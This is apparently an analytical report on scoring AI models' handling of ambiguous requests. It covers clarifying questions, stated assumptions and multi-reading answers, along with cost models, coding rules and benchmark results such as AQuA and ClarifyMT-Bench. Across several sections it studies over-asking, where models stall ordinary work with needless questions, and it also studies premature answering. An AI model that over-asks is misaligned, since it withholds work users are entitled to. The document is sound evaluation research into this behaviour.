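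The weak point is the assumption that users judge the trade correctly. Users who never notice the wrong guesses may believe the first tool is right 99% of the time. If those users switch off its questions, we can conclude only that a question costs them more than 0.02. Other signals are even harder to interpret, because a user who ignores a question may find it annoying, not have seen it, or not know the answer. Berant and colleagues gave their model the costs as numbers and left inferring them from users' feedback to later work.

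Preferences also can't replace permission. Tang and colleagues insist that a system verify what the user has authorized rather than infer it from behavior. A user who has accepted every past clean-up without comment has shown that they don't want questions, but has not agreed to let the system delete records that might belong to different people.

How often agents ask questions is separate from how many questions users will tolerate. Gulati and colleagues tested three models from late 2025 on office tasks with some of the necessary information removed. Each model completed 100 sessions and could ask a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

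Gulati and colleagues call the first of these models an over-clarifier, but the rate alone doesn't support the label. Every task lacked some information, though an agent could succeed at some of them without it. Whether 52% is too high depends on how many of those questions were worth their cost, and the simulated user supplied the missing information at no cost. The models do differ in how they behave, but these differences don't measure how much questioning users would tolerate.

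### What developers ask of their models

A developer's written rules can settle some cases without any measurement. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition on 29 October 2026. The edition's foundation is faithfulness to human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, this requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally.

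The current edition of OpenAI's Model Spec says a model should respond to an ambiguous request by covering all the possibilities if it can, and by asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative as needed, the commentator thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example about comparing job offers, in which the model may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

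Questions become more important when the model acts for the user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives several of OpenAI's examples. A model with permission to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 should do so without asking, but must stop if the bank details change. Before booking a business trip to London, it should agree with the user on a budget of at most $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings. If a user once asked for help resisting impulse orders of sweets, the model should ask one question when they order a chocolate cake, but none when they order cupcakes for a child's class.

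The invoice rule fits the cost calculation well. If one routine invoice in 10,000 is fraudulent, paying a $4,000 invoice without asking has an expected loss of 40 cents, which is less than two minutes of an accountant's time costs. If one in 20 invoices with new bank details is fraudulent, the expected loss is $200, so asking is clearly worthwhile. The cupcake rule depends on p instead, because the context makes it very likely that the user doesn't want the old request to apply.

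Other rules are absolute limits. The model must not exceed the agreed budget or time for the London trip even if doing so would serve the user. If the user tells it to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, it may not invent a death in the family to qualify for an exemption. It has to admit failure and ask whether the user will pay. The developer has ruled out these options before any costs are compared, much as Tang and colleagues discard unauthorized actions.

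OpenAI made the choice depend on stakes and on the user's presence in earlier editions too. An early edition, which survives in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, had an "interactive" setting. When it was on, the model by default wrote in a chatty style and asked clarifying questions. When it was off, the model dropped the chatty behavior. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reports that a later edition listed stating assumptions and asking "when appropriate" among its guidelines, which are the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec and can be overridden by context alone. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) warned of a model that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. It told models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask as appropriate.

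One current rule requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise, even when the task looks like an evaluation. A model that follows this rule will be as careful with a mock customer database as with a live one. If the evaluator sets L close to zero because the test deletes no real data, the model loses points for doing what its developer asked. The evaluator should set L to the loss that the same deletion would cause in real use.

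Written rules are public, specific and easy to apply, but they don't settle the hard cases. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they don't show what a model should do when the considerations conflict. They conflict, for example, in the choice between returning two lists and asking one question about the Meyers and Okafors. The rules also change. The October 2026 revision of the Model Spec moved the control of side effects from the highest level of authority, which users can't override, to one they can, so a scoring key based on the Model Spec needs to give the date of the edition.

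Scoring against written rules also measures compliance rather than benefit to the user. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests that OpenAI built to measure compliance. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new edition of the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 written rules and found inconsistencies between the rules and the models' behavior.

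One developer's rules are also a poor standard for another developer's models. Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models, and thezvi contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. An evaluator who compares Claude with GPT models by OpenAI's rules holds Claude to a standard that Anthropic never adopted. Costs to the user are a fairer basis for comparing models from different developers.

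### One instruction, three settings

The same instruction, "Remove the duplicates from the customer list," can come from someone at a desk, someone talking to a voice device or someone who leaves an agent running overnight. The probability that different spellings count as duplicates stays at 0.8 in all three settings, but the costs of a question, a longer answer and a wrong guess differ.

At the desk, the chat values apply. On a voice device, b rises to 0.4 because the user has to listen to both lists, and c falls to 0.1 because a spoken "yes" is quick. A spoken assumption takes a little longer to hear than a written one takes to read (r = 0.05). Without the rows in view, the user catches a wrong assumption only half the time (d = 0.5) and needs more effort to repair it (e = 0.3).

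The overnight agent works on the live database, and nobody will reply before morning. The penalty is 10 points for wrongly merging two people's records and 0.2 for leaving two duplicates in place. Waiting for a reply wastes the night, which adds 0.45 to the penalty for anything that needs the user's decision.

| Response | At a desk | Voice device | Overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent commitment | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
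| Stated assumption | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Multi-reading answer | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Clarifying question | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The user at the desk should get both lists, and the user of the voice device should get a question. The overnight agent should delete only row 2 and leave a note that it kept different spellings. Both of its commitments in the table follow the literal reading because silently merging the spellings would score −1.2. In the multi-reading answer, the agent prepares two lists of rows to delete and waits for the user to choose.

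The note raises the score from 0.04 to 0.58 because the literal reading leaves rows 3 and 5 in the database, and a user who wanted them gone can still have them removed in the morning. After a merge, the user could only learn of the damage from the same kind of note. Reversibility therefore lowers the loss from a wrong guess and also lets the user act on a stated assumption.

A user's presence alone can change which response scores best. If someone is watching the agent and replies at once, the 0.45 penalty for waiting drops to zero. The agent should then prepare both lists and let the user choose, which scores 0.90, compared with 0.85 for asking a question and 0.58 for deleting row 2 and leaving a note. Preparing both lists remains the best response until the penalty for waiting reaches 0.32.

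A model can adapt only to a setting described in its input. If nothing in an item indicates that a device will read the answer aloud, or that the user is away until eight o'clock, the evaluator can't fairly mark the model down for treating the conversation as an ordinary chat. One line in the application developer's instructions is enough to describe the setting.

### Scoring under a range of values

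Even careful measurement leaves doubt about the exact penalties to set, and using a range of values avoids having to defend one. It also tests whether a model responds to the penalties at all. On AmbigQA, the policy that Berant and colleagues trained asked questions in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It gave answers covering several readings in 29% of conversations at the lowest penalty per word and 9% at the highest. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training. Before training, the same model asked more often as the penalty for asking rose.

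Such averages can hide individual items on which the policy doesn't respond to a change in cost. Berant and colleagues therefore looked at the cases in which a higher cost changed whether asking was the best choice. When the cost of a question rose from 0 to 20, the policy made the right change in 45% of these cases on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. For multi-reading answers, when the cost per word rose from 0.1 to 5, it made the right change in only 9% of cases on AmbigQA and 14% on PACIFIC.

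A range also shows which judgments about an item depend on the costs. The next table gives the best response to the customer list at the desk for nine combinations of c and b, with everything else unchanged.

| Question cost | b = 0.05 | b = 0.10 | b = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.04 | Question | Question | Question |
| c = 0.15 | Both lists | Both lists | Question |
| c = 0.30 | Both lists | Both lists | Stated assumption |

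Silent commitment scores at least 0.23 points less than the best response in every cell, so the evaluator can mark it as the wrong choice without settling the costs. The choice between asking and returning both lists does depend on the costs, so an evaluator who can't narrow their range should accept either response on this item.

The range of costs still has to be realistic, because an average over all combinations gives an absurd cost as much weight as a common one. This happened with the cost of 5 points per word in the experiments by Berant and colleagues. Measured times can set the middle of the range, and differences between users can set its width. Results for each combination are more useful than their average, because readers who know their own users can look up the results for the costs that apply to those users.

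## Sorting real responses into the categories

Each of the six sample responses to the customer list does only one thing, but real responses often do several. For example, a model may return a list, mention its assumption and end with a question. Two people who sort such a response by the category names alone can easily choose different labels. They are more likely to agree if they answer a fixed series of factual questions about the response and a program derives the label from their answers.

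### Five decisions

The *coder* is the person or judge model that labels a response. The coder needs the instruction, the answer key, everything the user would see and, for an agent, a log of its actions. The coder shouldn't know which response the evaluator expects on the item, because that could sway close decisions. The decisions come in this order:

1. Did the model produce a result? Record a complete result, a partial one or none. If there is none, record whether the model explicitly declined.
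2. For which readings? Compare each result with the key and record every reading it matches, or "neither".
3. Did the response name a reading? Record whether the user can see which reading the model followed, and whether the response mentions another.
4. Did the model ask a question, and would the reply change the result? Try out each plausible reply. The question concerns the readings if different replies make different entries in the key correct.
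5. Did the model stop or go on? Record whether it left the disputed part of the work open until the user replied.

For lists of customers, a program can make the second decision. For ordinary text, a judge model can make it separately from choosing a category, as in *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025). The conversations in that paper introduced things such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum before the user asked "Why can it fly?" The judge picked a category and also extracted each thing the response named. The category "answer attempt" included responses about the helicopter alone and responses about both the helicopter and the owl, so only the extracted names could distinguish them.

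The fourth decision follows a rule in *What Is a Clarification?*, where one prompt lets a model ask a clarifying question only if plausible readings lead to different answers. The same test works on questions a model has already asked. "Should I sort the list by name?" affects the output but not which rows remain, so it isn't about the readings. The prompt also requires the model to be able to provide the different answers reliably. An evaluator who wants identical responses to get identical labels, whichever model wrote them, should drop that condition.

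A program then goes down the following table and assigns the first label that fits.

| Recorded facts | Label |
|---|---|
| Separate results for two or more readings | Multi-reading answer |
| A question about the readings, with the disputed work left open | Clarifying question |
| A result for one reading, and the response names that reading | Stated assumption |
| A result for one reading, and the response names no reading | Silent commitment |
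| No result, but the response names two readings without choosing | Other hedged answer |
| No result, and the model explicitly declines | Refusal |
| Anything else | Other |

Su and Cardie's judge prompt shows why a program should derive the label. Their judge recorded separately whether each response refused, asked a clarifying question or answered, so a response could count as both an answer and a question. The judge also filled in a fourth field, "only answered", which should be true when a response answers without refusing or asking. For GPT-4.1 on questions rewritten to have one reading, the judge recorded an answer in 100% of cases and a refusal or question in 0%, so "only answered" should have been true for 100%. The judge marked it true for only 93.1%. One line of code could have computed this field from the other three and avoided the errors, which affected about 170 of 2,460 responses.

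### Hard cases

The next table applies the procedure to responses that mix categories.

| Response | Result | Readings named | Question about the readings | Work left open | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Done, 3 rows remain. Would you like anything else?" | Three rows | None | No | No | Silent commitment |
| "I've removed row 2. Before I go on, do different spellings count as duplicates?" | Partial | Intended | Yes | Yes | Clarifying question |
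| "I merged different spellings, so 3 rows remain. Is that what you wanted?" | Three rows | Intended | Yes | No | Stated assumption |
| "Only identical rows, or different spellings too?" | None | Both | Yes | Yes | Clarifying question |
| "List A has 5 rows and list B has 3. I'd use list B." | Both lists | Both | No | No | Multi-reading answer |
| "Done, 3 rows remain." (The assumption appears only in a hidden reasoning trace.) | Three rows | None visible | No | No | Silent commitment |

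**A closing offer.** An offer of further help, such as "Would you like anything else?", isn't a clarifying question, because the model has already chosen a reading. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, gives its judge the same rule. Herlihy and colleagues, however, allow no questions in a direct response, so under their definitions the offer would take a complete answer out of that category.

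**A question with a provisional answer.** Removing row 2 is right on either reading, and "before I go on" leaves rows 3 and 5 undecided. The model that merged the spellings also asks a useful question, but only after merging them. Riedler and colleagues exclude questions that follow a commitment, while Su and Cardie count any clarifying question, even one next to a full answer. Both rules are defensible, and with separate fields an evaluator can switch between them and recompute the labels without rereading the responses.

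Some chat responses are hard to categorize. For example, "I removed the identical row. Should I merge different spellings too?" could be a pause partway through the task or an offer to do more. A workable rule is to treat the task as unfinished only if the response makes that clear. For an agent, you can often tell from the log, which shows whether the agent removed rows 3 and 5 before the user replied.

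**A question that lists the options.** A question that names both readings is still a clarifying question, not a multi-reading answer, because the user doesn't yet have the list they asked for. Riedler and colleagues accept such questions. Ellinger and Groh define clarification as a request for more information "without offering interpretations", but their own example asks whether the user means the helicopter or the gnat. Scoring should follow the example rather than the definition, because the definition excludes the questions that are easiest to answer.

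A response that contains both lists is a multi-reading answer even if it recommends one. The recommended reading should be recorded in its own field, since it matters when an evaluator decides how much credit a hedge should earn. A single list with a remark about the other reading is harder to classify. If the list has six rows, "Here are the 3 rows; on the strict meaning, only row 2 would go" practically gives the user the second result, but with six thousand rows, a similar remark only describes work the user would still have to do. Such a remark should count as a second result only if the user could act on it without doing the job themselves.

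**An assumption that the user may never see.** If an assumption appears only in a hidden reasoning trace, the user can't object to it, so the response is a silent commitment. An assumption in a code comment helps only if the user reads the comment. In the chat example, a stated assumption scores 0.832 when the user catches 70% of mistakes. If it were in a comment and the user caught only 10%, it would score 0.616, barely more than the 0.60 for silence. The coder should record where the assumption appears. A comment can count as a stated assumption if the user asked to review the script, but not if the agent ran the script itself and then reported "Done".

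The trace is still worth keeping as a separate field. It can show that the second reading appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, which is a different fault from overlooking that reading. A trace that doesn't mention the second reading is weaker evidence that the model overlooked it, since the trace may omit things that influenced the answer.

### AQuA's four levels

AQuA, Jang and Kim's benchmark of questions about photographs, shows how much scores can depend on how the categories are defined. It divides its items into four levels.

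| Level | Situation | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The question identifies its target | "What food is on the baking tray?" | A direct answer |
| 1 | A vague word has one obvious target | "What toppings are on this?" (one large hot dog) | An answer about that target |
| 2 | Two or three targets are plausible | "What is this player doing right now?" (two players) | An answer for each target |
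| 3 | Many targets are plausible | "What shape is this furniture?" (a full room) | A clarifying question |

Jang and Kim chose photographs for Levels 1 to 3 by the number of prominent objects in each. The photographs come from COCO, a public collection in which a box marks each object's position. The prominence score weights an object's relative area at 0.7 and its position relative to the center of the picture at 0.3. An object counts as prominent if it scores above 0.6. Level 1 uses pictures with one prominent object, Level 2 uses those with two or three, and Level 3 uses those with five or more. GPT-5 wrote the questions and expected answers, and GPT-5-mini filtered them. Two human annotators had to approve each test item, which left 3,600 items, 900 per level.

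Prominence is an imperfect measure of what a question could mean. In one Level 3 item, the question is "What color is this?" and the picture shows sky, rocks, grass and a horse. A model trained on AQuA gave the color of the horse. This counts as an error in the benchmark because the correct response is a request for clarification, but many people would probably have assumed that the question was about the horse.

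Jang and Kim tested the expected responses on 200 items, 50 from each level. Three annotators per item chose between answering directly, listing the targets and asking for clarification. The majority choice matched the expected response on all 50 Level 0 items, 48 Level 1 items, 32 Level 2 items and 32 Level 3 items. People disagreed mainly about scenes with three or four plausible targets, where either listing or asking seemed reasonable, and about which objects stood out.

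Always following the human majority would therefore score only 64% on Levels 2 and 3 of this sample. After training on AQuA, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 82.22% and 86.33% on those levels of the full test. It matched the expected responses more often than people did, so it probably learned the conventions of the benchmark as well as a general skill. GPT-5-mini both supplied the training rewards and judged the test, which encouraged this. The wording of the questions may also have helped, since a classifier that Riedler and colleagues trained on the question text alone separated Level 2 from Levels 0 and 1 with 83.7% accuracy.

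### What AQuA's judge looks for

GPT-5-mini judges which strategy a response uses, and its prompt instructs it to ignore the question and consider only the answer. This may prevent it from substituting its own opinion of what the question required, but it also removes information needed to classify some answers. For example, "The fries are crinkle-cut" explains what "these" refers to if the question was "What style are these cut in?", but the same sentence explains nothing if the question was "How are the fries cut?"

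To be labeled Level 1, an answer must say what the vague word refers to and then give the fact. For the question about the fries, the expected answer first identifies "these" as the big pile in the foreground. The reply "They're crinkle-cut" is correct, but the judge labels it Level 0 and the benchmark counts it as the wrong strategy. Jang and Kim introduce Level 1 as inferring the target and answering directly, which this reply does. The human check doesn't support the stricter rule either, because it combined Levels 0 and 1 into a single option, answering directly.

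The table gives the percentage of responses with the expected label. "Told the strategies" means that the prompt described the four responses and when to use each.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, told the strategies | 94.56 | 59.0 | 10.67 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.00 | 5.22 | 4.44 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told the strategies | 99.11 | 8.0 | 10.68 | 30.11 |
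| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on AQuA | 99.56 | 77.0 | 82.22 | 86.33 |

GPT-5's Level 1 score rose from 0.67% to 59.0% when the prompt told it to explain the vague word before answering. In another experiment, GPT-5 judged and revised its own responses over ten rounds, and its Level 1 score rose from 60% to 95%. The original 0.67% therefore mainly measures how rarely GPT-5 adds an explanation without being asked, and doesn't show that it misunderstood "this". A separate check found that 98.4% of its answers across all levels were consistent with the picture, though a correct description of the wrong object would also pass. If direct answers counted as correct on Level 1, GPT-5's overall score could rise from 22.86% to as much as 47.7%.

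The scores on Levels 2 and 3 are better evidence that models overlook or ignore ambiguity, but they also depend on how the levels are defined. A Level 2 answer must not use bullet points or recommend one option. A Level 3 answer must explain why clarification is necessary and must not list the options, so "Do you mean the white truck or the red one behind it?" doesn't qualify as Level 3. The prompt that describes the strategies includes an instruction to ask politely but none to leave out the options, so a model can follow it and still get the wrong label.

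The judge can label responses that mix strategies "Unknown". It gave that label to 178 of the 3,600 responses GPT-5 wrote without the strategy prompt. Even if all 178 were sensible questions on Level 3 items, GPT-5's score on those items would rise only to about 21%. The judge may have labeled other such questions Level 2, and the accuracy figures don't show how many. Still, the broader finding that models usually describe one target and stop seems sound, and it fits the behavior Su and Cardie observed with factual questions.

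The 98.5% agreement between AQuA's judge and human annotators shows that the judge follows these definitions, but not whether the definitions are right. The figure combines 200 judgments about consistency with the picture, five of them wrong, and 200 about strategy, one of them wrong. The annotators decided whether the judge had labeled each response correctly. If the definition puts "They're crinkle-cut" in Level 0, an annotator who applies it will agree with the judge, even if the reply is exactly what a user would want.

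The sample was also fairly easy. All the responses came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before and after training, and the trained version had learned to write in the forms that the judge recognizes. The result is little evidence of how the judge handles the mixed responses of other models.

Riedler and colleagues avoid the main problem when they reuse AQuA. They combine Levels 0 and 1, so a direct answer is correct on both, and they show their judge the question. For a list of targets, the judge checks only that the response presents at least two targets and answers the question for each, with or without bullet points.

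### Checking the coders

Riedler and colleagues' check of their judge is a good example to follow. Two people labeled 100 responses from AQuA and 100 from ClearVQA, another set of questions about pictures, without seeing the judge's labels. This *double coding* shows how often people agree with each other, which is needed to interpret how often a judge agrees with them. On AQuA, the two people agreed on 91% of responses, and the judge agreed with each of them on 89–90%. The judge agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other, so clearer definitions would probably help more than a better judge. On ClearVQA, the people agreed on 97% of responses but the judge agreed with them on only 90–91%, so the judge was less reliable than the people there.

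Raw agreement can be misleading when one category is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance, given how often each uses every label:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 95 of 100 responses are silent commitments and a judge gives that label to all 100, agreement is 95%, but chance agreement is also 95%, so κ is 0. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, κ between the judge and each person ranged from 0.76 to 0.80.

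Kappa can still look tolerable when the judge misses a whole category. Suppose people label 180 responses as silent commitments, 10 as stated assumptions and 10 as clarifying questions. The judge labels every stated assumption a silent commitment and gets everything else right. Agreement is 95% and κ is about 0.65. An evaluator should therefore report, for each category, how many of the human-labeled responses the judge found and how many of the judge's labels were correct.

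The same breakdown is useful for each tested model. Ellinger and Groh compared their judge with one author's labels on 500 responses, 100 from each of five models, and report 98% agreement and a κ of 0.916. Eight of the ten disagreements were on responses from Qwen3-32B, where agreement was 92% and κ was 0.804. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, agreement was 100% but κ was undefined because both coders put all of each model's responses in the same category, so those 200 responses couldn't test whether the judge can tell categories apart.

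Evaluators need to sample rare categories deliberately. Riedler and colleagues wanted their AQuA sample to include needless lists, so they took some responses from a model whose internal activations they had altered to encourage listing. A simpler method is to draw responses from each of the judge's categories, including the largest. Suppose a judge finds 100 clarifying questions among 5,000 responses. A person checks 50 of these and confirms 48, then checks 50 of the other 4,900 and finds one clarifying question that the judge missed. Scaling both results up to the full groups gives an estimated total of 96 + 98 = 194, almost twice the judge's count. One miss in 50 is too little evidence for a precise estimate, so the evaluator should check several hundred responses from the large group.

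Even a large sample of ordinary responses may contain few that are hard to place, so the evaluator also needs a test set of borderline responses. The set can start with the hard cases in the table, with perhaps ten wordings of each. Pairs that differ in one relevant detail are especially useful. For example, two responses could give the same five-row list, with one ending "Would you like anything else?" and the other "Would you like different spellings merged too?" Other pairs should differ only in ways that don't matter, such as bullet points or length, to test whether the label stays the same. Two people should label the set independently and settle their disagreements by making the rules more precise. The judge's prompt should not include any of these responses as examples. The evaluator can then rerun the judge on the set whenever the prompt or the judge model changes, and should report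 agreement on this set separately from agreement on ordinary responses.

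## Measuring whether a model asks too often or too rarely

Once every response has a label, the evaluator can count the clarifying questions. The count alone doesn't show whether a model asks too often, because that depends on which items it asked about. The test therefore needs both ambiguous items and *clear control items*, which have only one reasonable reading. Each response then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the item was ambiguous and whether the model asked a clarifying question.

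| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | A: useful question | B: missed question |
| Clear control item | C: needless question | D: correct silence |

The upper row should contain items where asking scores higher than answering, and ambiguity is only a proxy for that. The request for a customer list at a desk has two readings, but returning both lists scores higher than asking, so a question there is over-asking. Such items belong in the lower row or in a separate row.

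The best control items resemble the ambiguous ones. If rows 3 and 5 are missing from the customer list, "Remove the duplicates from the customer list" leaves the same three rows whether or not entries with different spellings count as duplicates. The instruction is worded the same as in the ambiguous item, so a model that asks about spelling here didn't check whether the answer matters. A control such as "Delete row 2" is much easier, because a model can recognize that it is unambiguous without looking at the list.

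### Rates that depend on the mix of items

The four cells give these rates:

recall = A / (A + B)

under-asking rate = B / (A + B)

over-asking rate = C / (C + D)

precision = A / (A + C)

Precision, recall and F1 have the same form as in the coverage score, but here they use counts of questions instead of results. Recall and the over-asking rate each use a single row of the table, so adding more clear items to a test doesn't systematically change them. Precision, F1 and plain accuracy (the share of all items in cells A and D) use both rows.

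A model that asks a clarifying question on every item has a recall of 1 and a precision of m, the share of items that are ambiguous. Its F1 is therefore 2m/(1 + m). The next table compares it with a selective model that asks on 60% of ambiguous items and 10% of clear ones.

| Ambiguous items | F1, always ask | F1, selective model | Accuracy, always ask | Accuracy, never ask | Accuracy, selective model |
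|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The selective model behaves identically in all three rows, yet it beats constant asking on the first two test sets and loses on the third. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the success rates of the two groups:

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − over-asking rate) / 2

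Balanced accuracy is 0.75 for the selective model on every mix, and 0.5 for both always asking and never asking. Every evaluation should report the scores of these two fixed policies for comparison, whatever its main metric. Without them, a reader could miss that an F1 of 0.74 is worse than the 0.89 a model could get by always asking.

Most test sets contain a higher share of ambiguous items than ordinary use does, so precision on a test can be misleading too. The selective model's precision is 0.86 when half the items are ambiguous. It would be 0.64 if only 23% of real requests needed a question, roughly the share of queries that Herlihy and colleagues' classifier marked as incomplete. More than a third of the questions users saw would then be needless.

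Balanced accuracy gives missed questions and needless ones equal weight, although a missed question is far worse before an irreversible deletion. An evaluator should therefore report the under-asking and over-asking rates beside it, so that readers can weigh the two errors themselves. The number of controls also matters, because with only 20, a single needless question changes the over-asking rate by five percentage points.

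### Telling incomplete requests from complete ones

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured both rows of the table for coding agents in *Ambig-SWE*, a poster at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They started with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that human annotators had judged complete enough to solve, and used GPT-4o to write a short summary of each issue that left out the details an agent would need.

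In the detection experiment, each agent received either the complete issue or the summary, along with one of three instructions about questions. The neutral instruction told it to ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details, and the strong one told it that its success depended on having them. Each cell below gives the percentage of incomplete issues on which the model asked, followed by the percentage of complete issues on which it asked.

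| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Two of these models come close to the fixed policies. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, and its accuracy was 0.50 under every instruction. Llama asked about almost every issue under the two stronger instructions, and its accuracy was 0.47 and 0.52. Judged by F1, Llama would look almost as good as Claude Sonnet 4. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete issues, Llama's F1 under the strong instruction works out to about 0.66, compared with 0.68 for Sonnet under the neutral instruction, where Sonnet's accuracy was 0.74.

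The instructions changed the results as much as the choice of model did. With stronger encouragement to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 went from missing four in five incomplete issues to missing one in eleven, but it also began to ask about a quarter of the complete ones. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement grew. A score under one instruction therefore shows only one of the possible balances between missed and needless questions for that model. Testing several instructions shows whether encouragement prevents more missed questions than it adds needless ones, as with Sonnet 3.5, or only makes the model ask more about everything, as with Llama.

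This was an easy test because the two versions differed so much. The summaries kept on average only about 18% of the words in the original issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that issues real users had left incomplete contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem than the summaries did. A model could do well on this test by noticing that a text is short and vague, but that would not help it with the customer list with and without rows 3 and 5.

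The experiment may also overstate under-asking in agents that explore before they ask, because it counted only questions in the first three turns. Vijayvargiya and colleagues justify this limit by observing that models rarely recover if they don't engage early. Yet they also praise the Claude Sonnet models for exploring the code first and asking only about what they couldn't find there. An agent that does this thoroughly may ask its first question on the tenth turn, and it would then count as not asking in the detection score. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are less useful today than the experiment's design.

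### Answering too early in a conversation

A model may have to decide several times in the same conversation whether it knows enough to answer. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) built 6,120 short dialogues to test this in *ClarifyMT-Bench*. They started with 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and had a language model write replies as six kinds of user.

For a request to plan a three-day trip, the precise user names Kyoto, the dates and a budget, while the vague user wants somewhere in Japan in early spring. Of the other four, one wanders off the subject, one makes contradictory statements, one gets a fact wrong (such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto), and one refuses to say more and tells the model to go ahead. According to the answer key, the model should answer after the precise reply or the refusal, and ask again after any of the rest. The prompt required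 each model to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is".

The answer key thus counts a question as correct in four of the six cases, so a model that always asked would score 66.7% and one that always answered would score 33.3%. The table compares six of the ten tested models with these baselines. Its last three columns regroup the published scores for the six kinds of user.

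| Model | Average | Asked when it should | Answered when it should | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.1 | 88.4 | 54.7 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.8 | 94.1 | 36.2 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 74.7 | 73.6 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.4 | 92.8 | 31.6 | 62.2 |
| o3 | 64.2 | 68.2 | 56.2 | 62.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 44.5 | 84.8 | 64.6 |
| Always ask | 66.7 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
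| Always answer | 33.3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Two models, o3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored lower than a model that always asks a clarifying question would. Ranking the models by balanced accuracy instead of the average moves Qwen 2.5 72B from third place to first. It also puts Qwen 2.5 7B above Gemini, although Qwen 2.5 7B is more than 14 points behind Gemini on the average.

These figures seem to only partly support Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models consistently clarify too little, especially as a conversation grows longer. After the user's first reply, eight of the ten models asked unnecessary questions more often than they answered too early. Gemini kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused to say more, and Luo and colleagues describe the low scores for such users as over-clarification.

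Premature answers are easier to see on the first turn, where every request is ambiguous. The models answered immediately in about 23% of these cases on average, ranging from 11% (Gemini) to 47% (Llama 3.1 8B). That is much less than in Su and Cardie's tests, where models hardly ever asked. The prompt probably explains much of the difference, since it describes asking as one of two options. Because the first turn has no clear requests, we can't tell from it whether a model that asked would have asked even if the request had been clear.

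The evidence for a decline over time is weaker still. GPT-4.1's reported score falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. But its second-turn score averaged over the six kinds of user is 72.1%, and 77.7% of 72.1% is about 56%. Multiplying the same two scores for each of the ten models gives its reported second-turn score to within one point. Apparently a model gets credit for the second turn only if it was also right on the first, so its score cannot rise. Judged on the second turn alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly declines (75.1% to 74.8%), and two models improve.

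Some entries in the answer key are debatable too. If a user replies "Is Japan safe to travel right now?", the natural response is to answer that and then return to the trip, but neither of the two permitted openings allows both. "Recommend a good movie" counts as ambiguous, though many people would be satisfied with one suggestion and a mention of its genre. The choice of items is also open to dispute, since the two annotators who decided which to keep agreed on 86% of a sample, with a kappa of 0.60.

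### HiL-Bench and Ask-F1

An agent working on a long task may need to ask several questions, and it may not discover what to ask until it has started. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) therefore score every question separately in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Their employer, Scale AI, released the benchmark in April 2026.

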